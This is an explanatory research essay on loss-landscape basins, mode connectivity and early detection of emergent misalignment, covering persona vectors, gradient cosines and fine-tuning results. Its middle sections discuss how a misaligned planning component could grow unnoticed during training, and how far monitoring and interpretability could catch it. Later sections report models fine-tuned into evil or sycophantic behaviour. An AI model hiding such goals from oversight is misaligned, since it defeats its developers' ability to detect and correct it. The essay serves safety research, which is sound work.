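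A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that a network can't be in two basins at once. The commenter defines a basin strictly, as a set of weight settings that implement exactly the same algorithm and differ only by internal symmetries, such as swapped neurons. Under that definition, each new piece of circuitry moves the network into a different basin. A mixture of memorising and general circuits is its own algorithm, with a higher *λ* than the finished general one. The peak that Cullen and colleagues measured fits this, since a network that contains parts of both algorithms should be more complex than one that has discarded the memorised answers.

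Much of this disagreement is about the word "basin". Suppose algorithms A and B both get every training example right, and the network outputs *a* × A + *b* × B. Any mixture with *a* + *b* = 1 fits the data perfectly, so these settings form a line of zero loss. The line looks like one valley in the loss, but under the strict definition each point on it is in a separate basin.

A needs larger weights than B, so we now add a weight penalty of 9*a*² + *b*². The best mixture is then *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. A network that starts at *a* = 0.99 reaches this mixture without crossing a barrier, even though A produced nearly all its output at the start. The strict definition still applies, but basins that narrow can't trap a training run. To predict whether the currently dominant algorithm will last, we need to know whether a barrier separates it from the alternatives.

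### What low-loss paths connect

Two solutions are mode-connected if some path between them has no barrier of higher loss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested whether such paths can link networks that work in different ways. They added a small box to the photographs in CIFAR-10, whose position revealed the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the original images relied on the picture. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture.

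Researchers found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of 18-layer ResNet, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the neurons were matched up. A single connected valley can therefore contain networks with different mechanisms, and the mechanism changes somewhere along the path.

Lubana and colleagues also state a theorem that such a path always exists if the network is sufficiently overparameterised. Commenters on the LessWrong essay questioned the proof. The main critic eventually concluded that an earlier theorem supports the claim, but only for networks that have a layer with at least two hidden neurons per training example. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that means at least 100,000 neurons in one layer. For ordinary networks, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

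Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path links two solutions, even after matching neurons, their mechanisms must differ. The reverse doesn't follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that two networks can have different mechanisms with no barrier between them. Algorithms A and B above are an example.

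*Git Re-Basin* argues that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once we account for swapped neurons. If so, differences in basin size could explain very little about which solution training finds. But as Lubana and colleagues point out, networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts. Their solutions may therefore be connected because they work in similar ways.

The best support for separate basins comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but formed two groups with high barriers between them. One group relied mostly on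 whether the two sentences shared the same words, so swapping "dog" and "cat" in "the dog scared the cat" could cause errors. The other relied more on sentence structure.

On a second task, recognising paraphrases, Juneja and colleagues tracked the groups during training. Some networks near the edge of the word-matching group drifted toward the other group, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it. The basin picture fits these results well, and a network's early position helps predict its final strategy.

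Even so, performance can vary within a basin. Mixing the weights of two word-matching networks gave a lower loss on the trick sentences than either network alone. *How Good Is a Single Basin?* reaches a similar conclusion about ensembles, which combine several networks' predictions. Networks confined to one basin could recover much of what networks in other basins had learned, but only when trained to imitate those networks.

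A low-loss path also isn't necessarily one that training will follow, because the loss has no slope along a flat valley floor. Lubana and colleagues took networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. When 60% of the original training images had contained a box, ordinary fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate gave these accuracies:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning designed to change the mechanism |
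|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the correct position, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The ordinary network performed well on images without boxes, but its predictions still followed the box whenever one appeared. This is probably because images without boxes hardly activate the box detector, so they produce little gradient to remove it. The alternative method adds one loss term that creates a barrier on the straight line back to the original weights, and another that makes the network's internal activity similar with and without the box.

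### Could a misaligned algorithm grow unnoticed?

The box detector was an old mechanism that survived, whereas the LessWrong essay is concerned with new ones. The essay argues that shaping the landscape to give an algorithm with the desired behaviour a much larger basin might not work. If a misaligned algorithm could achieve a lower loss, it might grow throughout training while an aligned one produces nearly all the outputs, and people using interpretability tools might mistake its early stages for noise.

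*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* describes a similar possible process for a component that plans how to pursue a goal. The component would first take over the few situations where planning is simpler than storing the right responses. It would take over more situations as it improved, and its goals might differ from the developers'.

We can check what the gradient would do to such a component. Suppose that the network outputs *f* + *s* × *g*, where *f* is the main algorithm, *g* is the output of the hidden component and *s* is its strength. With the loss ½(*y* − output)², where *y* is the correct answer, gradient descent pushes

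- *s* in proportion to the average of (error × *g*), and
- each weight inside *g* in proportion to *s* × the average of (error × slope of *g*),

where the error is *y* minus the output. If *s* is zero, nothing inside the component improves. The strength *s* can start to grow, but only if *g* already correlates with the errors that the main algorithm leaves. The data gradient therefore can't build a component that contributes nothing and wouldn't contribute after a small change in its weights. Weight decay would meanwhile shrink it.

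The gradient also depends only on what the component does to the outputs on training data. If an aligned and a misaligned algorithm give identical outputs there, the data don't favour either. The essay's scenario needs a misaligned algorithm that does better on the training data and whose unfinished versions already help. Suppose instead that a planning component has five parts, useful only in combination, each with a strength of 0.01. The gradient on each part is proportional to the product of the other four strengths, or 10⁻⁸. If partial versions are useful, as with a staircase function, the component can grow much faster, but every stage then affects the outputs.

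The effect could still be too small to notice. In plain gradient descent with small steps, moving any group of weights lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of that group's gradient, so moving the group a distance *D* in *n* steps of size *η* must lower the loss by at least *D*²/(*ηn*). With a step size of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, moving a distance of 1 requires a total reduction of only 0.0001, which is too small to see on a loss curve. The required reduction could be smaller still with Adam, because Adam enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are consistently small. The essay is right that a flat-looking loss can't rule out hidden growth, even though the growing component must be helping to lower the loss.

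Grokking is only limited reassurance that we could detect this growth by other means. Nanda and colleagues derived their progress measures from the finished algorithm, so someone watching the original run for an unknown algorithm wouldn't have had them. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding changes in behaviour have been retrospective in this way.

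The LessWrong essay leaves open whether the grokking result generalises. The modular addition network has far more weights than its task needs, whereas the essay describes real language models as underparameterised. Spare capacity may let two algorithms develop side by side, while in a fuller network they would have to compete for the same weights. Its author still guesses that deep learning generally works this way. A commenter on *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* is more doubtful, because the conditions that produce grokking differ substantially from those in language model training. Barez and colleagues list dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data among the differences, and say that no study has shown the quantitative results carry over.

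There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a dominant algorithm can be replaced during training. Barez and colleagues describe transformers that were trained on artificial sequences and first learned to work out answers from examples in their input, then switched to answers stored in their weights while the training loss was still falling. Early tests of these models would have misled researchers about how they would eventually work.

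### Features across pretraining checkpoints

Researchers can look for hidden development in language models by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for Pythia models using crosscoders, which describe the internal activity of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Some features first responded to particular word fragments and later came to represent broader grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. These changes continued after accuracy had levelled off, but accuracy is a coarse measure, so they may still have been lowering the loss.

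In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed character traits instead. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, they prompted the model to write text with and without the trait, then subtracted the average activations without it from the average with it. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, should make the trait stronger. They repeated this at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour.

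Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The steering effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the effect for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors pointed more than 70 degrees away from their final versions (a cosine similarity of about 0.3), but they could already steer the finished chat model. Later training on human preferences weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors but did not eliminate it.

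So a model can retain an undesirable trait that its ordinary outputs rarely show. But this trait wasn't hidden as it developed, because the method works only once the model can express the trait in coherent text when prompted. Traits may form earlier, but the method can't detect them at that stage.

### What the first gradient predicts about fine-tuning

A persona vector is also a good target for gradient measurements because researchers can choose it before fine-tuning begins. The target then doesn't depend on the run's own steps, so the measurement doesn't include the self-term that inflated the alignment cosines of image classifiers.

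In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took training examples with malicious answers and computed how gradient descent would change the model's activations if it could adjust them directly. Before training, the average cosine between this change and the evil persona vector was 0.0122. The measured average along a random direction was close to zero. A random direction could easily match 0.0122 on one token, but such chance values tend to cancel over many tokens.

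They then controlled the part of the gradient along the vector during one epoch of training. The scores for evil behaviour, from 0 to 100, were:

| Training data and direction | Unchanged | Forced away from the trait | Forced toward the trait | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, evil vector | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious answers, random vector | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
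| Normal answers, evil vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Forcing the sign had a huge effect, but removing this part of the gradient made almost no difference, so the model must be able to acquire the trait through the rest of the gradient. Forcing the sign is also a harsh intervention. Coherence scores fell from 89.4 to 31.0 in the runs forced toward the trait, and training past one epoch with the sign forced in either direction ruined the model's text.

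The cosine was more useful for choosing a defence. In preventative steering, researchers add a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the vector is strong enough, the activations contain more of the trait than is needed to fit the training data, so gradient descent pushes the model away from the trait. With the evil vector added, the cosine changed from 0.0122 to −0.0214, and the trained model became much less malicious.

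Before running any cross-trait training, Grant and colleagues used the cosines to predict that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but not vice versa. At the highest strength tested, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

The gradient measurements did not always match the result of training. The initial cosine for sycophancy was slightly negative (−0.0013), yet undefended training made the model highly sycophantic. The hallucination vector shifted the gradient strongly but gave little protection. The signal is also short-lived. In undefended training on malicious answers, the cosine fell to −0.0041 by the end, after the model had acquired the trait.

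Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) computed the first Adam weight update for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and checked whether it would make prewritten misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones. Across 75 groups of prompts, the update's effect on these relative probabilities correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far they had moved at checkpoints up to step 375.

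Most of this predictive power comes from the prompts, because some are easier to shift than others whatever the training data. The cosines make this clear:

| Source of the first step | Cosine with the direction toward misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with its link to the prompts destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

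Ordinary chat data pointed more strongly toward misaligned answers than insecure code did, so a cosine thousands of times the chance value does not show that the data are harmful. Nadaf isolated the effect of intent by comparing insecure code with the same code presented as educational material. The push toward misaligned answers was about 7% stronger for the insecure version, and the difference was positive in 69% of the prompt groups. After training, the models' answers did not show this difference. A judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational one.

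Nadaf also extracted a small set of persona directions from the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. Removing them from the weight gradient made no difference, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. This agrees with Grant and colleagues' result. A gradient's component along a trait direction can help predict what training will do, even if training doesn't need that component to change the trait.

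Two other papers predict a fine-tuned model's behavior from measurements other than the first gradient. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that how often a fine-tuned model shows a trait in its training domain predicts how often it will do so elsewhere. The two rates are linearly related after a standard statistical transformation, and this holds across model families.

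There may be little time to act on a warning once fine-tuning starts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits and found that models moved mostly along one combination of them. When all the weights were trainable, the size of this movement levelled off by step 10 in all four architectures tested.

All these methods start with a trait that researchers can already describe and that the model can usually already express. The essay's hidden algorithm might not meet either condition. Another approach requires researchers to specify only a task, not the algorithm for solving it. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning small models on a task can show whether the ability to do it is about to emerge, and this has predicted its appearance in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

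A blind trial would test the safety concern more directly. One team could train a model on data containing a rule that takes a long time to learn, and a second model on similar data without the rule. It would then give another team checkpoints from both models, saved before the rule affected behaviour, without revealing the rule. If that team could reliably tell which model was learning something extra, early warning might be possible even for algorithms that nobody expected.
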